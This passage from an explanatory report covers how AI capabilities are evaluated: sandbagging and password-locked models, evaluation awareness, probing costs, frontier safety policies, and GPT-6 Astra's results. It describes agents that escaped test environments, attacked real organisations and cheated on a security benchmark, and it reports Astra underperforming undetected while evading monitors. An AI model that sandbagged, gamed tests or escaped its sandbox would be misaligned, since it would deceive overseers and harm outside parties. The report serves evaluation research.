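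All of these studies used models that researchers had instructed or trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for its own reasons. Such a model might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt and resist being unlocked. Le and colleagues leave open whether their method would work on sandbagging that arose naturally. The results show that evaluators can often undo an artificial lock when they have the right examples and access to the model's internals, but they don't measure how often evaluators would catch a real sandbagger.

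### Do models know when they are being tested?

A model has to recognise evaluations to sandbag only on them. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which frontier models behaved differently under evaluation. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models deliberately underperformed in a contrived situation without being told to.

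A model that recognises a test may do worse on it, try harder, or carry on as usual. It could also exploit a weak scorer without recognising that it is being evaluated, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats the two as separate topics and leaves all mention of evaluation out of its prompts. However, Le and colleagues used rewards to train a small model to give wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation. It answered 85% of questions correctly without such a hint and 4% with one, even when the hint used wording that it had not seen in training. Random guessing would have scored around 25%, so the 4% score shows that the model could tell which answers to avoid, though a model that hid its ability more subtly would not leave such an obvious sign.

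METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because developers who can catch crude cheating would probably catch worse misbehaviour too. If a later model cheated much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide its behaviour. METR says no ordinary evaluation before release could settle this, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

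### Does the task measure the right ability?

A score can be free of all these errors and still not measure what matters in use. Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most of the models then won or drew almost every game. The opponent always made the same moves, so the models only had to repeat the game they had seen. The results were accurate, but they no longer measured how well a model plays tic-tac-toe.

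Tasks taken from real work can have a similar problem. OpenAI points out that the coding problems in both benchmarks began as long exchanges between programmers, who could clear up anything vague. The model gets only the description and can't ask questions. A model that would have asked which function name to use gets no credit, although it might be better to work with than one that guesses correctly. Blandfort and Pawar's stand-in tasks, which had the right format but predicted real results poorly, are another example.

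Cheating can be evidence of an ability that the task was not designed to measure. The run in which GPT-4o flooded a server did not show whether the model could exploit the intended flaw, but it did show that the model could take that server offline. NIST decides what counts as cheating by asking what the model would have in the real situation. An attacker can search the internet but won't find a published walkthrough for a newly discovered target.

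### Can a model that lies also deceive in a task?

A model that might lie when an evaluator asks what it can do might also fail a task on purpose, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. A success is much stronger evidence that it has the ability. A model can say yes or no, or fail a task, whatever its abilities, but to pass it has to produce something that works, unless it cheats or gets lucky.

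Adding the possibility of hiding to the earlier Bayes' rule example shows how much this matters. The evaluator again starts at 50%, and a model with the ability again passes each task 60% of the time if it tries. There is now also a chance $d$ that such a model would hide the ability on every task. This time the scoring is sound, so a model without the ability never passes. After $n$ failures and no passes, the likelihood ratio is

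$$L = d + (1-d) \times 0.4^n$$

and the evaluator's belief that the model has the ability is $L/(1+L)$.

| Failures in a row | No chance of hiding | 1% chance of hiding | 10% chance of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 32% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 1.0% | 9.1% |

If a model would never hide an ability, repeated failures quickly become strong evidence that it lacks the ability. If there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hide it, the evaluator's belief that the model has the ability never falls below 9.1%, however many tasks it fails. To lower that figure, the evaluator needs evidence about hiding, such as a failed attempt to unlock the ability by fine-tuning. A single genuine pass shows that the model has the ability, however likely hiding is.

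Running a task has less advantage over asking the model if the model can cheat undetected, because it can then fake success as well as failure. With sound scoring, a probe can show that a model has an ability but can never quite show that it lacks one. Taylor and colleagues ran into this limit when they wrote the rules of their game. They had to forbid the honest models from losing more than five points on any task, because nobody could reliably check whether a model had lost an ability or was hiding it.

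## What does probing cost, and when is asking enough?

Guarding against misleading task results takes staff, computing power and time, while asking a model a question takes seconds and costs about a cent. The extra evidence is usually worth gathering when a company is about to release a frontier model and usually not when someone wants help with an email, but most decisions fall between these cases.

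### Staff time and access

In 2024, METR published an elicitation method that it hoped a small team could carry out within a month, if the team had some experience of the work and had already set up its software. METR still called the method labour-intensive, because people have to find and correct the model's failures.

Outside evaluators rarely get a month with a model before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two of them, AISI and Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time a team can run its existing tasks, but it can't do much to follow up on the failures it finds.

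Evaluators also need the right kind of access to the model. With "black-box" access, they can send prompts and read the replies. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and "white-box" access adds everything else, including the ability to fine-tune the model. Evaluators with only black-box access can't use fine-tuning, which is one of the better ways to bring out a hidden ability.

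The developer bears much of this burden. Its staff have to supervise the outside evaluators, a long evaluation can delay a release, and deeper access makes it easier for trade secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison. They don't estimate what the measures would cost, or how many additional dangerous abilities evaluators would find with better access.

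### Computing power: 68 open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 of the hardest and most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends after $300 of computing or 72 hours of work.

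Epoch AI ran five models and published the results in September 2026. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

A run of 68 attempts at $300 each costs about $20,000 per model, or roughly $10,000 for each problem that GPT-6 Astra solved. Epoch AI then gave the model more attempts, with larger budgets and different agent settings. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts the total cost at over $220,000, and the model solved five of the problems at least once.

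| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These 14 successes cost about $4,600 altogether, so about 98% of the money went on failed attempts. A model can stop once it finds a proof, but otherwise it uses up its whole budget. Hard tests therefore cost most when the model fails, and failure is weaker evidence than success. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and solved none. Three failures are still compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

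A test with easier tasks needs many more runs. METR describes its time-horizon suite as about 230 tasks with typically eight attempts at each, or some 1,840 runs per model. (Another METR page gives six attempts as normal.)

Tests also become less useful as their problems are solved. The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Future models may learn these solutions in training, so evaluators will have to leave the solved problems out when they compare models, and eventually find new problems.

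### People to compare the model with

METR's time horizon depends on knowing how long each task takes a person. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, one fewer than before, and estimated the rest. These long tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models, which can do nearly all the short ones.

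The shortage is easy to understand. Suppose METR wanted three professionals to do each of the 26 unmeasured tasks, and that a task takes 16 hours at $100 an hour. The bill would be about $125,000, and that assumes everyone finishes. For tasks that take a month of work, it would be about ten times as much. (The pay, hours and number of people are all invented.)

The additional tasks made the measurement more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times METR's estimate to 2.3 times. But METR calculates the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it leaves out any error in the estimated human times. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

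Measuring high reliability would be harder still. METR says a horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are difficult to design and time accurately. Faulty tasks would also distort the results more. If a model succeeds at 99% of tasks, one broken task in a set of 100 roughly doubles its apparent failure rate.

### A trial with 153 novices

A trial with human users is the most demanding kind of probe, because evaluators have to recruit people, train them and wait for them to finish. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without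 the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

Between June and August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and tried five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The only human guidance they had was safety training and an introduction to language models. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their plan in advance.

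The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The models might therefore have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With the rates they got, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and an analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose that analysis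 after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned one.

Even an imprecise trial can rule out a very large effect. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend planning trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase. The trial's interval excludes a fivefold increase for novices using mid-2025 models, but not for experts or newer models.

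The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. In a February note published by METR (2026), one of the researchers argues that money was not the main obstacle. He estimates that two well-known question-and-answer tests in biology cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build. Time was the greater obstacle. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and AI companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A team can run an existing question-and-answer test on a new model in days.

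A shorter trial may also fail to measure what the longer one was meant to test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices up to 13 hours on biology problems they could solve at a computer and found that AI models helped them substantially. The two findings are compatible, since advice that helps someone at a screen may not help them handle cells. But an evaluator who ran only the computer-based trial could easily have overestimated how much the models help in a laboratory.

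### Harm to outsiders

An agent taking a security test can break into real systems, while a model that only answers questions about its abilities can't. In 2026, agents from four companies reached the systems of real organisations during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Fortune (2026) and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

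| Company | Made public | How the agents reached the internet | Real organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | They exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment | Hugging Face, an AI software company |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Someone had left the test environment connected by mistake | Three |
| Meta | August 2026 | The same kind of mistake | One |
| Google | September 2026 | The same kind of mistake | Three |

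Fortune reports that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a security benchmark. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. In one case, 15 real systems ran harmful code that a model had published. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Google says its model did no damage and stopped each time it identified a target as real. It therefore saw no need to announce the incidents publicly, but it made sure the three companies knew.

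The same testing company, Irregular, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models got out. Anthropic uses outside partners because they offer an independent assessment and more varied tests than it could build itself. Those are good reasons, but when several developers share a partner, a weakness in that partner's testing can affect all of them.

Good elicitation made the accidents worse, because Anthropic tested the models' underlying abilities without the safeguards that its public models have. It says those safeguards would have blocked the intrusions. Leaving safeguards on makes a test safer, but the evaluator may then only measure how often the model refuses.

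After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own as well. Both had resumed by the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). While security tests are paused, nobody is measuring the abilities that made the tests dangerous. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and the Irish Times reports that OpenAI paused model development for two weeks.

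### What the money buys

Running a task produces a record that other people can check, whereas a self-report gives an evaluator only a sentence or a number. The Erdős test shows why having a checkable record matters.

OpenAI had not published GPT-6 Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch's software used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 had cost $545 to $572. If the unsuccessful attempts cost that much, the whole run cost about $37,000 instead of the intended $20,000. Because Epoch had kept the token counts, Adamczewski and Bloom could recalculate every cost. They withdrew credit for a third solution, which had cost $405. The correction isn't perfect, because the model could see its remaining budget and may have paced itself by the wrong figure, but anyone can follow what happened and judge how much it matters.

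Repeating a task separates luck from reliable ability. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 571 in only one of three, a difference that a single run could not have shown. Evaluators can repeat a test only while they have access to the model. When METR updated its suite in January, it re-measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

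A fixed set of tasks also allows fair comparison. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao on AI's recent results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. In the Erdős test, all five models tried the same 68 conjectures with the same budget. A difference of two successes to none could easily be chance, but GPT-6 Astra solved both problems every time it repeated them, so its own score probably wasn't luck.

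Finally, a record can help explain a failure. A model may find a correct argument and still be unable to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A mathematician reading the transcript of a failed attempt could see whether the argument or its translation into Lean was at fault, which matters to anyone who only needs the argument.

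### When is a test worth its price?

Suppose that someone is deciding whether to give a model a piece of work. After hearing the model's own answer, they believe with probability $p$ that it can do the work. They gain $G$ if they rely on the model and it is able, and lose $L$ if they rely on it and it is not. If they don't use the model, they gain and lose nothing. Relying on it without a test is worth, on average,

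$$pG - (1-p)L$$

Now suppose they can buy a decisive test, one that is always right, at a cost of $C$. They would use the model only if it passed, so testing is worth

$$pG - C$$

Testing is better than leaving the model unused if $C < pG$. It is better than relying on the model untested if $C < (1-p)L$. A test is worth buying only if it beats both alternatives:

$$C < \min\{pG,\ (1-p)L\}$$

In the earlier example of belief updating, a model's yes left the evaluator at 53%. If the work would bring in $100 and a failure would cost $400, then $pG$ is $53 and $(1-p)L$ is $188, so a decisive test is worth up to $53. Without a test, relying on this model would lose an average of $135. The limit changes with the belief:

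| Belief that the model is able | Most a decisive test is worth | Best choice without a test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | Don't use the model |
| 33% | $33 | Don't use the model |
| 53% | $53 | Don't use the model |
| 80% | $80 | Either |
| 90% | $40 | Use the model |
| 99% | $4 | Use the model |

Asking is enough when the available test costs more than the limit, which happens when the person is already fairly sure whether the model can do the task, or when little is at stake. If a good draft of an email saves $2 of someone's time and a bad one wastes $1, the limit at a 53% chance of a good draft is 47 cents, and they should just try the model. If a company has 1,000 pieces of work like the $100 one, the limit rises to $53,000, assuming that the model can do all of them or none and that nobody would notice the failures along the way.

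No real test is decisive. If an able model passes with probability $a$ and an unable one with probability $b$, and the person will use the model only after a pass, the test is worth up to

$$paG - (1-p)bL$$

With pass rates of 60% and 2%, a single attempt is worth about $28 instead of $53.

The cost $C$ should include any danger to outsiders. Anthropic found its three incidents in more than 141,000 security runs, or about one in 47,000. If an incident did $10 million of damage (an invented figure), the expected harm would be over $200 per run, four times the $53 limit. An evaluator who counts only staff and computing would miss this harm because outsiders bear it. Most tests, such as a set of arithmetic problems, carry no comparable risk.

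### Triage, routing and what to test first

Asking the model can help decide what to test, even when the answer can't settle whether to use the model. Suppose a test costs $40 in the $100 example. The test is worth up to $53 after a yes but only $33 after a no, so the person can test only after a yes and drop the other tasks. This earns an average of $11 per task, compared with $10 for testing everything. The gain is small because this model answers yes to 80% of the tasks it can't do. If it answered yes to only 10% of them, the person could rely on each yes without a test and earn an average of $25 per task.

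Trials with people need a similar filter. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's effect on users from its benchmark scores, and running a trial only as a spot check or when the prediction crosses a set limit. They would have to fit the prediction to earlier trials, and few good ones exist yet. METR's note on the biology trial suggests running one about twice a year and relying on benchmarks in between, but adds that this works only if developers can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

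Developers should test a model for a dangerous ability even if it says it lacks that ability. A model that is sandbagging would say the same, and a missed danger usually does far more harm than a false alarm. If the harm from wrongly treating a model as safe is 1,000 times the benefit of rightly doing so, the developer needs to be over 99.9% sure the model is safe before skipping the test. No self-report measured so far comes close to justifying that confidence.

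Self-reports are more useful for routing ordinary work between models. Suppose a small model costs 50 cents per attempt and a large one $5, the large one always succeeds, and a program checks the results. If the small model fails, the large one does the job and only 50 cents is lost. Trying the small model first therefore saves money on average whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If that chance is 53%, testing the small model beforehand would save at most 24 cents on average, which is less than the cost of an attempt. Models' forecasts on coding tasks are too high but often rank tasks better than chance, which may be good enough here. If nobody can check the result, a wrong answer can cost much more than 50 cents, so the case for testing first is stronger.

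The rule can also change which uses a company tests first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can process invoices, with $100 to gain or lose, and a 95% chance that it can review contracts, with $1,000 to gain and $10,000 to lose. A decisive test is worth up to $50 for invoices and $500 for contracts. If the tests cost the same, the company should test the contract work first, even though it is more confident about it. If the 95% was the model's own overconfident estimate and the true figure is 80%, using the model untested would lose an average of $1,200 per contract.

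All of these calculations need a value for $p$. To get a reliable one, someone has to run some tasks first and rerun some of them when the developer changes the model.

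## What do safety policies and regulators accept as evidence?

Releasing a frontier model may put people outside the company at risk, so several developers have published policies that set *capability thresholds*, levels of measured ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Under these policies, the company decides whether a model has reached a threshold mainly by measuring how well it performs tasks when testers try to bring out its full ability. OpenAI's list of acceptable evidence includes automated tests, expert attempts to misuse the model, laboratory studies and outside evaluations, but does not mention a model's own account of what it can do.

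GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The evidence one developer chooses to accept can therefore influence what regulators later ask of all developers.

### Who the evaluators must imitate

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), evaluators try to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". They test the model at its highest settings, using a version of it that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, evaluators should also fine-tune it. OpenAI treats any single result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

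The adversary depends on the threshold. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. For biological weapons, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. Testing whether a model can correct a beginner's laboratory mistakes therefore provides little evidence about the Critical level.

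Anthropic's policy of May 2025 also had evaluators imitate a realistic attacker who might have bypassed the safeguards or stolen the model. They tested models without safety training and allowed for scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0, which introduced Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, sets rules for the reports' contents, publication and external review, and has the old safety levels in an appendix. The task results are now part of a broader argument about risk.

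Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3, September 2025), evaluators give the model scaffolding and other aids so that the results reflect what other people are likely to build with it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, match the skill of realistic attackers, and reduce the risk that a model sandbags.

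| Policy | Whose elicitation the evaluators match | If they cannot rule out the ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | The adversary in the threat model for each threshold | An internal group weighs all the evidence; work on safeguards starts once a crossing "appears likely" |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025, since replaced) | A realistic attacker, who may have stolen the model | The company strengthens its safeguards |
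| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | People likely to build systems with the model | An alert level below the threshold triggers a response plan |
| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Realistic attackers, and expected users | The developer adds a safety margin and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable |

The last column matters because many results fall between a clear yes and a clear no. Suppose that the 95% confidence interval for a model's score runs from $\ell$ to $u$, the threshold is $\tau$, and the evaluators allow a margin $m$ for elicitation they may have missed. They have shown that the model is above the threshold if $\ell \geq \tau$. They have ruled this out only if

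$$u + m < \tau$$

In the earlier security-test example, the interval was 31% to 58% and the threshold was 50%, so the team had neither shown the ability nor ruled it out, even with no margin.

Under its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could keep its existing safeguards only if it showed that a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold, although it had not established that it had. OpenAI leaves more to discretion. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The group uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

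Evaluators can do elicitation poorly even when a policy addresses it. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. The policy also called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic had no method that could predict such a buffer with confidence. It considered the resulting risk low. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush elicitation.

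### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra shows how task results lead to safeguards in practice. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, of every severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. ("Hardened" means that the makers have added extra protection.)

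Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but published no scores. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

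On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI released the model two days later, after training it to refuse more harmful requests and limiting its most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers.

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some work on Astra in August. It kept smaller training runs going under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large run for future versions, four days before it declared the threshold reached. This may be consistent with the rule, since OpenAI had set new security requirements by then, but nobody outside the company had to agree that those requirements were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, had already objected that it was "very unclear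 what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was still under way in mid-August 2026. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described reviewing safety before each new stage of development and using safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

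### The evidence OpenAI published

Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report that accompanied the release. These results compare Astra with its predecessor:

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break out through software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
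| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks, with at least one success | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular ran the last two tests, and OpenAI ran the others.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI believes this score may be too high, because Astra may have seen some of these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws.

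OpenAI's experts ran the tests closest to the wording of the threshold. They gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could supervise the work for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra needed less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

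These results are strong evidence that Astra can attack well-protected software without human guidance. They don't fully establish that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because the two expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened". Elicitation may also explain part of the difference, because OpenAI gave the model web access and Irregular tested it without the public internet.

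OpenAI had to decide how much success was enough. For its biology tests, it lists scores that would suggest a model has reached each threshold, but it lists none for its cybersecurity tests. Outsiders also can't check the most important result, because OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details. It did so because others could have used the information before the makers fixed the flaws.

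### When a refusal counts as a pass

The biology results show how a scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Because Astra often refuses questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI calculated a second score that counts every refusal as a success. This is the cautious option METR allows for spurious failures.

| Test for the High level | Score | With refusals as successes | Mark set by OpenAI |
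|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra scores below the threshold on the hands-on knowledge test if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. With the adjustment for refusals, it passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. OpenAI thinks two of the four tests may no longer distinguish between strong models, and says further laboratory trials with people could change the conclusion.

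OpenAI also found that Astra had not reached Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement. These negative findings are harder to defend than the positive one in cybersecurity, because they depend on the model having tried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when researchers deliberately pushed it to evade its monitors. That does not show that Astra held back in the biology tests. For sandbagging, the framework calls for either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

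### When the tests run out

A test can help rule out a dangerous ability only while models still fail it. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and another model scored 76% three months later. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because the strongest models were scoring close to the maximum. Developers can write harder tasks, as OpenAI did for Astra, but these take time to build and may soon become too easy.

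Automated AI research is an even harder case, because the thresholds describe the effect on a whole company or field. Anthropic's threshold covers AI that doubles the rate of progress. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this means progress in AI capabilities overall, not the productivity of its researchers. No single task can show whether a model has done that. Evaluators would have to estimate how fast the field would have moved without the model.

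OpenAI still uses tasks for its own version of this threshold. A model reaches High in self-improvement if its effect is equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. In the main test, models look for 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% (32 of 41), below the mark OpenAI had set. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI notes that this doesn't show that Astra could design and run training at frontier scale.

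By February 2026, most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability no longer provided useful evidence. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It warned that ruling out that the model had crossed it required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. At first, five of the 16 thought this was likely or already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reports that all of them had either meant something easier or become more pessimistic on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 thought the model could do it. Anthropic had reason to ask again, because some of the first answers were inconsistent with the same people's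 other answers. But a follow-up limited to people who had said yes could only lower the count.

Even if the true count was zero in 16, up to 17% of similar staff could have said yes, by the formula for repeated failures. The survey also measured only staff opinion, and the staff could all be wrong about the model. Anthropic did not rely on the survey alone but also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for all later models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

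### Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Having one Claude model rate another's contribution is close to a self-report, though the ratings cover work already done rather than what the model might be able to do.

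A short calculation shows which errors could explain the increase. Let $\theta$ be the share of work that Claude really leads, $s$ the chance that the rater recognises such work, and $f$ the chance that it wrongly gives Claude the lead. The measured share is

$$s\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

In February the measured share was under 1%. Unless Claude was already leading more than half of the work and the rater was missing nearly all of it, the rater's false-positive rate $f$ must have been under 2%. If the error rates were the same in August, a measured 26% means Claude led at least 24% of the work. A constant, slight tendency to overcount Claude-led work could therefore explain very little of the rise.

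The error rates may have changed, because by August people may have been sharing much more of their work with Claude, and shared work is harder to classify than work a person clearly did alone. The result also depends on how "leads" is defined, since people were still supervising. To check the index, Anthropic could have people who had not seen the models' ratings classify a random sample of the same work. The earlier evidence gives some reason to do this, because models that reviewed finished code written by models like themselves greatly overestimated how often it worked.

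### What people believe about their own speed

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025.

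Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 39% longer.

The 19% slowdown does not show how current tools affect programmers' speed. METR began a larger study with newer tools in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without it, which may have removed the tasks where AI helps most. METR considered the data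 weak evidence and decided to redesign the study.

The first trial is a good reason to distrust staff estimates of how much faster AI makes them. If Anthropic's staff misjudged their time by the same factor as METR's programmers, a reported doubling of speed would be an actual gain of about 34%. Nobody has shown that the factor applies to other people, newer tools or research work, so it can't be used as a correction.

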